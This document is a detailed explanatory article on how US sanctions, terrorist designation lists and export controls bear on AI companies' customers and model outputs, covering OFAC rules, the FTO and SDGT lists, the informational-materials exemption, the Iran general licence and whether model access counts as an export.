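# How sanctions, export controls and terrorist designation law shape what AI models may say and to whom

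## Which laws limit what AI companies may offer, and to whom?

Companies that run AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell a service to strangers all over the world. Three bodies of law restrict that trade. Economic sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, organisations and governments, and sometimes with whole countries. Export controls restrict where sensitive goods, software and know-how may go. Terrorist designation laws make it a crime to support groups that a government has formally listed as terrorist. Legislators wrote these laws with banks, shippers and arms dealers in mind, and the US statutes do not list subjects that a model may not discuss. Many countries have such laws, but US law matters most here because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and must obey it in every market.

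### Sanctions

The main US sanctions statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat that arises largely abroad, then freeze property and forbid transactions connected with that threat. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) turns the president's orders into detailed rules and enforces them. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) traces the office to December 1950, when President Truman blocked Chinese and North Korean assets during the Korean War. OFAC now runs dozens of sanctions programmes, nearly all under IEEPA. The Cuba programme is based on an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act.

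A list-based sanctions programme applies to named targets, most of whom are on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), which has thousands of entries. Everyone on it is a blocked person, which means Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to that person and may not do business with them. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is also blocked, even if it isn't listed, when blocked persons together own half or more of it. For example, a firm owned 30 percent by one listed oligarch and 25 percent by another is blocked.

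Comprehensive sanctions, such as those on Cuba and North Korea, ban most dealings with an entire country or territory, so the customer's identity hardly matters. The ban covers a schoolteacher in Pyongyang even though she has done nothing that would put her on a sanctions list.

Many sanctions programmes named after a country only list individuals and organisations. In early 2024, for example, the State Department listed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, as terrorists. OFAC's *Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian-Related Assistance and Critical Commodities* stressed that this did not place Yemen or any region of it under sanctions. An agency was not blocked merely because a Houthi member ran it. Under that guidance, a company that cut off every user in Sanaa would have gone well beyond what sanctions law required.

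US sanctions apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to everyone inside the United States, and to US companies, including their foreign branches. The sanctions on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also apply to certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other foreigners may not cause an American to break the rules, so a foreign reseller who passes a US model on to a blocked customer is also at risk.

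If a flagged customer is in fact a blocked person, the company must freeze the customer's property, which for an AI company would presumably include prepaid account credit. If the customer is in a sanctioned territory but no blocked person is involved, the company must reject the transaction. Either way, it must report to OFAC within ten business days. The company may proceed with a transaction if the law exempts it or OFAC has licensed it. Some licences are general, meaning that anyone who meets the terms may rely on them without applying. OFAC issued six general licences for Yemen in 2024, including one for telecommunications, mail and certain internet-based communications. Congress has also exempted trade in information through the Berman Amendment, though how far that covers an AI model's answers is unsettled.

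OFAC may impose a civil fine on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a forbidden customer. As of January 15, 2025, the maximum under IEEPA was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and OFAC still gave that dollar figure in its June 2026 guide. For a subscription that costs $20 a month, the $377,700 limit applies. A company therefore has more to lose from wrongly accepting a customer, which could in theory bring a six-figure fine, than from wrongly refusing one and losing a small subscription fee.

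The danger is smaller in practice than in theory. OFAC weighs eleven factors before it acts, including recklessness, the harm done and the quality of the company's compliance programme, and it can close a case with only a cautionary letter. It may halve the base penalty for a company that reports itself. OFAC also encourages companies to consider tools that estimate a customer's location. But it has ten years to bring most cases, and companies must keep their records for that long.

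### Two terrorist lists

The United States keeps two main lists of terrorist groups, which news reports often confuse. The State Department keeps the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs), which Congress created in 1996. President George W. Bush created the list of Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs) by signing Executive Order 13224 on September 23, 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The SDGT list is a sanctions list under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and both the State Department and the Treasury can add to it.

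The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) sets out three findings the Secretary of State must make to list a group as an FTO. The group must be foreign, it must engage in terrorism or "terrorist activity" or retain the capability and intent to do so, and it must threaten US nationals or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests. Officials assemble a file of evidence, part of it often classified, and the Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Treasury and gives Congress seven days' notice. A short announcement then appears in the Federal Register. *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation of Los Choneros and Los Lobos* (2025), for example, states that the Secretary found "a sufficient factual basis" for listing two Ecuadorian gangs, gives their aliases and makes the listing effective on publication. A listed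 group can challenge its listing in court, and the Secretary must review each listing at least every five years.

Once a group is designated a foreign terrorist organization (FTO), anyone subject to US jurisdiction who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. Material support includes services, training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. Foreign members of the group may not enter the United States, and the Treasury can order banks to block the group's assets.

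An SDGT listing makes its target a blocked person, and the target can be an individual, company or financial backer as well as an armed group. FTO status is the more severe of the two, because it brings in the material support crime and lets victims sue those who support the group (The National, 2025). But wilfully dealing with an SDGT is also a crime, under IEEPA.

The lists have different criteria and consequences, so a group can be on both, one or neither. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian Islamist group whose leader Ahmed al-Sharaa became the country's president, was on both until July 8, 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked its FTO status but left its SDGT listing in place. In August 2026 he announced the end of that listing too, according to the law firm Willkie's *U.S. removes Syria from State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (2026). At the same time, Syria came off the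 list of state sponsors of terrorism, which applies to governments.

The Taliban, who have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, are on the SDGT list but were not on the FTO list as of September 2026. Rubio told a House committee in May 2025 that his department was reviewing whether to make them an FTO, and according to a Department of Defense brief (2026), the step was still under consideration the following February. The US government has probably hesitated partly because it deals with the Taliban, for example over detained Americans, without recognising them as a government. Members of Congress have at times also considered how a new FTO listing would harm commerce, diplomacy and humanitarian work, and that harm is large when the group runs a country.

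Washington has meanwhile used other measures against Afghanistan. In March 2026 it named the country a state sponsor of wrongful detention, a label separate from both terrorist lists, according to Dawn's *US designates Afghanistan 'State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention'* (2026). In September the State Department urged American companies to use extreme caution when doing business there, according to Hakimi's *Washington Warns US Companies Over Dealing With Taliban-Ruled Afghanistan*. The Haqqani Network, which is part of the Afghan Taliban, is a designated foreign terrorist organization (FTO). So is Tehrik-e Taliban Pakistan, a separate movement with a similar name that fights the Pakistani state.

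For an AI company, the Taliban are a blocked person, but that status does not extend to Afghan students. A model can accurately call the Taliban "a US-designated terrorist group" because they are on the Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT) list, but it would be wrong to call them a "Foreign Terrorist Organization", which is a separate designation.

### How the FTO list has grown

The FTO list changed slowly until 2025. The State Department added 18 groups in the decade before President Trump's second term, and none between December 2021 and his return, according to Task & Purpose's *The US designated more terrorist groups in 2025* (2025). On his first day back, Trump ordered a process for listing drug cartels. The State Department added the first eight criminal groups on February 20, 2025, bringing the list to 76, according to the February edition of the Congressional Research Service's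 list (2025).

| Period | Added to the FTO list | Removed | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 20, 2025 | | | 68 |
| February to May 2025 | Six Mexican cartels, Tren de Aragua, MS-13, the Houthis, two Haitian gangs | | 79 |
| June to September 2025 | Balochistan Liberation Army, Los Choneros, Los Lobos, four Iran-aligned Iraqi militias, Barrio 18 | HTS | 86 |
| October to December 2025 | Antifa Ost (Germany), one Italian and two Greek far-left groups, Cártel de los Soles, Clan del Golfo | | 92 |
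| January to June 2026 | Lebanese and Sudanese branches of the Muslim Brotherhood, Brazil's Comando Vermelho and Primeiro Comando da Capital | | 96 |
| July to mid-November 2026 | Chone Killers, Los Viagras, Juárez Cartel, Los Tiguerones, Los Lorenzanas | | 101 |

The total of 101 is a sum of announced changes, not an official figure, so an unnoticed listing or revocation would make it wrong. Two other counts are consistent with it. *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists eighteen additions between June 2025 and July 2026. María Verza of the Associated Press counted 21 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups in September 2026 and 22 by November 13.

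The kind of group on the list has changed along with the number. Verza (2026), in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, points out that the label once applied to organisations that use violence for political ends, whereas the cartels want money. The statute can cover such groups because only one of the two definitions it relies on requires political motives. The other covers violent acts such as hijacking and assassination, largely regardless of motive.

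The change is awkward for AI companies because Comando Vermelho and the Primeiro Comando da Capital are part of everyday life in Brazilian cities, and many people there have ordinary reasons to ask about them. A bank, by comparison, can screen for al-Qaeda without troubling many customers. Some of the new entries are also hard to identify. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, told Task & Purpose that colleagues had questioned whether Cártel de los Soles officially exists. A company cannot check its customers against the membership of such a group. When OFAC answered a similar question about the Houthis in 2024, it could only point to the members it had listed by name and advise people to use all the information they had.

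News reports of a "terrorist" listing often don't make clear which list is meant. *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists* (Nagle, 2026) reported that on November 13, 2026 the State Department designated Los Lorenzanas a Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO), while the Treasury sanctioned Los Mendoza and Los Huistas as terrorists. In late August, State had designated three Europe-based groups, two of which advocate Palestinian rights. The Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on 'far-left terrorism'* (2026) called them "transnational terrorist organizations", a term that matches neither the FTO list nor the Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT) list. Two weeks later, the FTO list showed no group with that designation date, so these were probably SDGT listings.

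### Export controls

The Commerce Department restricts exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. "Items" include software and technical know-how as well as goods, so the rules can apply to a file sent over the internet. They can also apply to a conversation inside the United States that releases controlled technology to a foreign national (a "deemed export"). Commerce's lists of restricted foreign companies are separate from OFAC's. Permission under one system does not carry over to the other. In 2024, for example, OFAC warned shippers that its Yemen licences did not authorise anything that export controls forbade.

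### Access limits and output limits

To obey these laws, a company can set access limits, which restrict who may use a model, and output limits, which restrict what the model will say to permitted users. For example, an access limit might prevent people from opening accounts in North Korea, and an output limit might prevent the model from writing recruitment speeches for the Islamic State, whoever asks.

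Sanctions law almost entirely limits who can use a model, rather than what it may say, because it forbids dealings with certain people and places. A student in Ohio who asks for a history of Hamas brings no blocked person into the transaction. The crime of material support also requires a recipient, but the support can be advice, so what the model writes can matter as well as who receives it. Export controls can also depend on both the user and the technical content of an answer. None of these laws gives a company a direct legal reason to refuse a whole topic to everyone. When a model does refuse one, the company's own caution or another country's law is the more likely cause.

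Official documents can add to that caution. In its chart of emblems, ODNI advises that a group's logo on someone's devices may help show that the person supports an FTO or "consumes FTO messaging". The chart is only meant to help people recognize the emblems and doesn't ban anything, but a company lawyer who had read it might well prefer that an image model never draw the Hezbollah flag, even for a textbook.

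Companies control access to their models mainly through terms of service and account checks. In the terms of service, users promise, for example, not to be a blocked person or to use the model for terrorism. The company checks part of that promise by looking at the user's internet address, phone number and payment card, and by comparing names with the SDN List. Companies limit the model's output mostly through system instructions, training and filters. System instructions are text that the company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In training, the company rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others until the habit is part of the model itself. Filters are separate programs that block requests or replies that match a forbidden pattern. A filter can also affect access if it flags an account for closure.

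Where a company places its controls matters because the lists keep changing. A screening program can load a new SDN List the same day, but updating a model through training takes much longer. A model that learned from 2024 texts that HTS is a terrorist organisation under US law may still treat it as one long after August 2026, unless the company retrains it or supplies the current facts some other way. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download gives up nearly all of these controls. Anyone who runs a copy can remove the filters and rewrite the system instructions. Only the effects of training remain in the copy, and further training can undo them.

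### Penalties

The three bodies of law have similar criminal maximums, and whether a violation leads to a civil penalty or a prison sentence depends mostly on what the company or its staff knew. The table gives the maximums in the federal statutes, with the civil amounts as adjusted for inflation in January 2025.

| Law | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
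| Sanctions under IEEPA, civil | Dealing with a blocked person or a sanctioned territory without an exemption or licence | None | $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |
| Sanctions under IEEPA, criminal | The same | Wilful | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |
| Material support to an FTO | Giving the group money, goods, services, training or expert advice | Knowing, including knowledge that the group is listed or engages in terrorism | Fine and 20 years in prison; life if someone dies as a result |
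| Export controls, civil | Exporting or releasing a controlled item without the required licence | Generally none | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |
| Export controls, criminal | The same | Wilful | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |

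## Does sanctions law exempt an AI model's answers as information?

People in Tehran can lawfully read an American newspaper's website despite the US embargo on Iran, because Congress took trade in information out of the president's sanctions powers. The same exemption is much less certain to protect a chatbot's answer to someone in Tehran. OFAC's rules exempt finished material but not material made to order, and a chatbot writes its answers to order. But those rules may be narrower than the statute allows, and for Iran a separate licence may permit some AI services anyway.

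The exemption matters only when information crosses the border of a sanctioned country or a blocked person is involved. An AI company might rely on it to serve a customer in Iran, or to buy Iranian newspapers and books to train a model on.

### What the statute exempts

The exemption is in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the section of IEEPA that lists the president's powers. The president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, whether or not the exchange is commercial and regardless of the material's format or how it travels. Congress gave examples, including publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, but the list is not exhaustive. Another clause in the section protects letters, phone calls and other personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

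The exemption limits the president, and therefore OFAC, but Congress can still restrict information by passing another law, as it did when it made material support a crime. Some sanctions also rest partly on statutes other than IEEPA. The exemption applies even where OFAC's rules for an IEEPA programme don't mention it, according to TURBOFAC, a private database of sanctions law, but it may not apply to bans that rest on the United Nations Participation Act. One heading in TURBOFAC's *General Note on Prohibitions, Licenses and Exemptions as Applied to Social Media* refers to people "not eligible for IEEPA exemptions" and cites the terrorism sanctions rules, so a company should not assume that the exemption covers everyone on the SDGT list.

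Congress also excluded from the exemption certain material whose export is controlled for nonproliferation or counterterrorism reasons, and material covered by the espionage laws. A model's explanation of a controlled missile technique would not become exempt just because it was text. The exemption refers to two sections of an export statute that Congress repealed in 2018, and TURBOFAC notes that the repeal may affect the exemption's scope.

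### Why Congress wrote it, and then widened it

Before 1988, the US government seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Treasury nominally allowed Americans to import Cuban publications, but importers had to pay into blocked US accounts, so the Cuban seller could not get the money. Courts generally accepted such rules, reasoning that they restricted trade and affected speech only incidentally. Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which barred the president from using sanctions powers to regulate trade in such materials "directly or indirectly".

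OFAC read the new exemption narrowly. Its 1989 regulations excluded anything intangible, such as a telecommunications transmission, and any unfinished material. The broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million for the television rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana, with three quarters of the money going to the Cuban organisers. OFAC refused to license the deal, and in 1990 a New York judge upheld OFAC's reading of the law.

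In 1994 Congress added the word "information" and the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission" to the exemption. The negotiators wrote in the conference report that no embargo may restrict the import or export of information that the First Amendment protects, a passage the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania quoted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). The change plainly overruled OFAC on intangible material, which is why websites qualify today. But Congress did not mention OFAC's rule about unfinished material, and OFAC has kept it.

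### Material made to order

In the Iran regulation, for example, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, the exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", or substantive changes to existing material. Americans may not provide services to "create, or assist in the creation of" informational materials, or pay advances for unfinished work, though they may prepay for subscriptions to widely circulated magazines and other periodicals. The exemption also does not cover exports of software subject to export controls. An American AI company could thus buy an archive of old Iranian newspapers as training data, but would need a licence to commission new essays from writers in Iran.

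The closest precedent for AI is the prosecution of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who sold Iranian customers ChemPlan, a program containing price and scientific data about chemicals. Users could enter their own figures, run "what if" scenarios and generate customised reports, and a witness testified that the packages were tailored to each customer's industry. Amirnazmi argued that ChemPlan was exempt as information. In 2011 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld both his conviction and OFAC's rule. It reasoned that OFAC may regulate "custom-made materials crafted to suit the unique specifications of a particular purchaser" but not mass-produced material.

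Much of that description would fit a chatbot. But the ruling's weakness is that the judges deferred to OFAC's interpretation under *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024 but left earlier decisions standing, so the ChemPlan ruling remains a precedent in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. A court elsewhere would now have to decide for itself what Congress meant.

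OFAC has also changed its view of which edits are exempt. In September 2003 it ruled that correcting the grammar of an Iranian author's manuscript, or reordering its paragraphs, might be a substantive change. After meeting publishers, it decided in April 2004 that ordinary copy-editing was exempt. That July it allowed newspapers to edit an Iranian's article to make it more cohesive or argumentative. Those rulings concerned publication in the United States, but they suggest that an Iranian who asks a chatbot to tidy a finished essay has a better claim to the exemption than one who asks it to write the essay.

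The Justice Department uses an even narrower definition in its rule restricting sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain foreign buyers. The definition, published in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, covers only "expressive material" and excludes technical and functional data. A dataset built to a buyer's specifications is not exempt, because it does not exist when the parties sign. If a company links several existing databases for a fee, the result is not exempt either, because the linking is a substantive change. The rule does not govern OFAC's programmes, but a government lawyer could easily apply its reasoning to a model that combines many sources into a new answer.

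### What the TikTok rulings changed

The broadest readings of the exemption come from 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department forbade American companies to distribute the app, host it or carry its traffic. The government described these as limits on deals between businesses, but they would have kept more than 100 million American users from using TikTok.

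Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect. Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban* quotes a passage in which he likened TikTok to a news wire and called it primarily a conduit of informational materials. On October 30 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all the Commerce prohibitions in a separate suit by three people who earned money from their videos. Nichols also blocked them all on December 7, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

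The two courts disagreed about the meaning of "indirectly". The Pennsylvania court found that the prohibitions regulated information indirectly, whatever the government intended, because they would stop people exchanging videos across borders. Nichols looked instead at the government's purpose. Official documents showed that it wanted to stop Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans, and both aims were about controlling information. In his example, the government might be able to shut the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers, but it could not use IEEPA to cut off the paper's ink supply in order to stop the news.

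The government also relied on OFAC's rule on unfinished material, arguing that most TikTok videos do not exist until users engage with the app. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania declined to enter a "technical and metaphysical debate" about when a video exists. It read the ChemPlan decision as protecting the wide exchange of information, which shutting down a platform with some 700 million users plainly threatened. Nichols criticized the rule more harshly, writing that it "parrots rather than interprets" the statute and did not account for the possibility that a ban on a service might really be an attempt to control information. But he accepted that many restrictions on marketing services were probably lawful.

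In these preliminary rulings, each judge decided that the plaintiffs were likely to win. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before any court reached a final judgment. In 2024 Congress passed its own law against TikTok. The information exemption did not block that law because the exemption limits only the president, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

### From a web page to a subscription

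Suppose a schoolteacher in Isfahan, who is not a blocked person, wants to learn about US immigration law from an American company's website.

If she opens an article that the company published last year, the exemption almost certainly applies. The article already existed, every reader gets the same text, and the law covers exports in any format. The company may also do routine work to present the article. TURBOFAC's *Examples of Transactions Exempt as Incident to Underlying Informational Materials Transactions* includes listing existing information on a website in various formats.

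A search engine does a little more for her, because it assembles a list of existing pages in response to her words. Ranking links and copying a line from each page looks much more like presenting information than creating it, so the exemption probably still applies. The Justice Department's example of linked databases suggests otherwise, but it involves new facts about particular people. The case is different if the engine adds an AI summary, because the summary is new text written for her.

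If she asks a chatbot the question, the answer does not exist until the model writes it, and the model may fit it to her circumstances, for example by explaining which visa suits a teacher with two children. Under OFAC's regulation, this appears to be a service that creates informational material, which the exemption would not cover. The same words could be exempt if the company had written them in advance and posted them as a help page, which is odd because she would learn the same thing either way.

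If the teacher pays $20 a month for the chatbot, the fee does not defeat the exemption, which covers commercial exchanges. If the answers are exempt, OFAC could hardly let her receive them but forbid her to pay, because Congress set out to end that use of blocked accounts. The magazine exception is of limited help. A magazine subscriber also pays for issues that nobody has written yet, but every subscriber receives the same issue, whereas the teacher is buying the right to order whatever text she likes. A paid AI plan may also include file storage, programming tools and agents that carry out tasks, and a company would have difficulty describing all of that as information.

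### Information or service?

The best argument for exempting a chatbot's answers starts with the statute, which does not require information to exist before someone asks for it. Congress exempted "any information" in any medium, and in 1994 it said it was correcting OFAC's narrow readings. It listed news wire feeds, whose customers pay for stories that reporters have yet to write. Customisation is also a poor reason to withdraw protection from an ordinary explanation of chemistry or immigration law. The concern in the ChemPlan case was that an expert had tailored a product to help Iran's chemical industry, whereas a public chatbot offers everyone the same model on the same terms. Cutting a whole country off from such a system would have a large effect on the exchange of information, and the Pennsylvania court judged restrictions by their effect.

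An AI model's answer is arguably a service because the company runs computers on the customer's behalf, takes her instructions and produces something for her alone. Translators and lawyers also deliver words, and few people would say that an American lawyer's advice to an Iranian oil company is exempt because it arrives as a letter. A broad exemption for generated text would let blocked companies buy business plans, software and engineering help from American firms. Congress knew about OFAC's rule on unfinished material when it amended the law in 1994 and left the rule in place.

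Nichols's test would probably favour the government too, even though he ruled for TikTok. The Iran embargo is meant to put economic pressure on Iran, and a ban on selling AI services there would mostly be a by-product of that aim. Nichols relied on *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeal in which a businessman wanted to travel to Cuba to arrange imports of political posters. The appeals court upheld the travel ban because the government's goal was to deny Cuba hard currency and make a political statement against its regime. By that reasoning, an embargo may make it harder to exchange information as long as that is not its purpose. The result could be different if officials announced that they were cutting off chatbots to control what Iranians read.

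A company might instead rely on the clause on personal communications, since a chat resembles an exchange of letters. In the TikTok case, government lawyers argued that users' messages fell outside the clause because they had value for the platform. Nichols rejected this because a telephone company also profits from calls, and he held that only value passing between the people communicating counts. His reading helps a company that carries messages between two people, but an AI company is in a weaker position because it supplies one side of the conversation itself and may charge for it.

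On balance, a cautious company should treat generated answers as a service that needs a licence, at least while OFAC's regulation stands. A court might accept the argument for exemption, especially for general information offered free to the public. But the company would have to risk a penalty to find out, so it has good reason to look for a licence first.

### When speech itself is the service

OFAC has at times treated ordinary speech as a service. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American non-profit, organises conferences in the Middle East where participants meet political figures, some of whom are blocked persons. In a 2022 letter, OFAC said that giving blocked persons a platform to speak was a service to them. The foundation sued, and OFAC withdrew the letter, so no court tested its theory. In August 2024, OFAC published FAQ 1190, guidance that grew out of the dispute.

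If, as that theory holds, an organiser provides a service by letting someone speak at a conference, then a company surely provides one when its chatbot drafts the speech. The withdrawal gives AI companies only limited reassurance, because a chatbot supplies new material rather than just a place for speakers to present their own views. It more strongly suggests that OFAC will back away from an aggressive reading when challenged.

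The First Amendment may protect speech even where the statutory exemption does not. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Americans could no longer provide services to the officials he listed, including the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Two human rights advocates who had worked with Khan's office, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued in Maine. In July 2025, in *Smith v. Trump*, Judge Nancy Torresen blocked enforcement of the ban against them while the case continued. She found that the order probably violated the First Amendment because it barred all speech-based help to the prosecutor, even on investigations unrelated to the United States or its allies.

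The decision gives Americans who advise a listed person a strong argument, but an AI company could not rely on it without showing more. Smith and Radhakrishnan wanted to speak for themselves, on subjects they had chosen. A company would have to persuade a court that text a model generates for a customer is also protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Whether the text is protected also affects the statutory argument, because the 1994 conference report described the exemption in terms of information that the First Amendment protects.

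### What the Iran licence permits

A general licence gives AI companies a more practical way to serve ordinary Iranians than the exemption does. Since 2010, OFAC has allowed Americans to provide certain internet services to people in Iran. At first the services had to be free and intended for personal communication. General License D added paid services in 2013, and OFAC updated it in 2014. OFAC issued *General License D-2* on September 23, 2022, during protests in Iran, and U.S. Treasury officials said it was meant to help Iranians counter their government's surveillance and censorship.

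D-2 dropped the word "personal" and authorised services "incident to the exchange of communications over the Internet". The older rules gave six examples, such as email, blogging and social networking. Gibson Dunn's *United States Expands Sanctions Authorization of Internet-Based Activities* explains that D-2 added social media and collaboration platforms, video conferencing, online games, e-learning, automated translation, web maps and user authentication. D-2 also covers cloud services that support any of these, or that support any other transaction the Iran rules authorise or exempt. On May 17, 2024, OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved the licence into the permanent regulations, with some changes.

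Neither the licence nor the new regulation mentions artificial intelligence. The omission from D-2 is not evidence of OFAC's intent, because D-2 came out two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots were familiar by May 2024, but OFAC still did not add them to its examples. It was evidently thinking about computing, because at the same time it announced a limit on the power of laptops and tablets that Americans may send to Iran, out of concern that someone might connect many of them to make a high-powered computer.

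A service can qualify without appearing among the examples, because OFAC calls the list "illustrative but not exhaustive" in guidance reproduced by TURBOFAC. An AI translator fits the words "automated translation", and an AI tutor could reasonably count as an e-learning platform. A general chatbot is harder to classify. OFAC lists "chat" beside instant messaging and email, which suggests conversation between people. A model that drafts a letter to a landlord comes closer to that than one that writes a marketing plan, which does not obviously help anyone communicate.

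A chatbot company may find more support in another part of the licence, OFAC's separate list of authorised software and hardware, which includes mobile apps and the "services necessary for the operation of such software". OFAC has confirmed that Americans may export apps in this category to Iran if the apps meet the category's export-control conditions. A chatbot's phone app cannot work without the model on the company's servers, so the company could argue that OFAC has authorised the model's answers along with the app. The counter-argument is that the whole list concerns items "incident to communications", and the company's lawyer would have to explain what communication the chatbot serves. The company's argument is still stronger than one based on the information exemption, because it does not depend on when the text was created.

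Even on a generous reading, the licence does not let a company knowingly provide paid services to the Iranian government, though the company may offer the government authorised services that are free to the public. The licence does not cover services to other blocked persons. It applies only to Iran, so it does not cover users in North Korea. It also does not require companies to serve Iranians, so a company can still leave Iran off its list of supported countries. Where the licence is unclear, a company can apply for a specific licence, which OFAC considers case by case for unlisted communication services and for other work that supports internet freedom.

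The licence covers software only if it also meets an export-control condition. An app generally qualifies if it is classed as EAR99, the Commerce Department's catch-all for less sensitive items, or falls in a class that covers mass-market encryption software. A chatbot app may well qualify.

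## Can export controls reach access to a model and the answers it gives?

Export controls clearly cover sending a controlled file abroad, but it is much less clear whether they cover letting a foreigner use a program that stays on an American server. For years the Commerce Department told cloud companies that giving this kind of access was not an export. In June 2026 it took the opposite position and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used its two newest models. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it.

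When someone abroad uses an American model, the export might be the model's weights, the use of the model, or technical information in its answers. The legal case for control is strongest for the weights and weakest for ordinary use.

### The weights

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an export normally means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a company would need a licence to send a design to India, it also needs one to show it to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, unless she has become a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

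A model's weights fit export controls fairly well, because they are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect the public, because the weights stay on a company's servers when it offers a model online. The control would mostly affect the company's own foreign employees.

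The Biden administration did try to control weights. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump took office, its Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered large clusters of advanced chips and the unpublished weights of advanced models (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025). In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later it had promised a formal repeal but had not issued one, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The rule therefore has no practical force, and Commerce did not rely on it against Anthropic.

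### Using a model over the internet

A person who uses a chatbot receives text and never gets a copy of the model. Commerce considered much the same situation when companies began renting out computers and software online. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) sets out three opinions in which it advised such companies:

- In 2009 Commerce considered a customer who uses a provider's computers to produce controlled data and then exports the data. It concluded that the provider is not the exporter.
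- In 2011 it added that the provider therefore does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it advised that no export of software takes place when people use an application online without downloading it.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to describing a chatbot. Commerce issued these opinions in response to particular companies' questions, and they are not regulations, but the cloud industry relied on them. Commerce still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

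Under a 2016 Commerce rule, a company may store properly encrypted technology on most foreign servers, and no export takes place until the company gives a foreign person the means to read it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on another 2016 rule, on what counts as a "release" of technology. Commerce explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer but not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

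The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek and others do this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving access begins to look like a slow way of handing over the technology. But the regulations do not treat other slow methods that way. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that computers run, but the deemed export rule leaves out object code. Distillation is also little reason to worry about a person who wants help with a spreadsheet, even if it is a reason to worry about a laboratory that sends millions of questions.

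Sanctions law reaches further here because it covers services as well as items. OFAC's Russia sanctions, for example, extend to certain cloud-based services. An AI company may therefore need OFAC's permission to serve a customer even if nothing it does for that customer is an export.

### Controlled know-how in an answer

A model's answer can be an export even if using the model is not. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer can export technology in a phone call, and a chatbot could presumably do the same in a reply. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some model outputs. The objection about release does not apply here, because the user has received the answer.

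But the regulations exclude published information. Unclassified technology is generally no longer subject to them once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example in a library book or on an open website, however sensitive the subject. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to OFAC's exemption for existing informational materials and traces both to the First Amendment. But OFAC's exemption depends on whether the material itself already existed, so a newly written explanation probably doesn't qualify, even if every fact in it is old. The Commerce exclusion depends on whether the information is public, so a model should be able to put it in new words.

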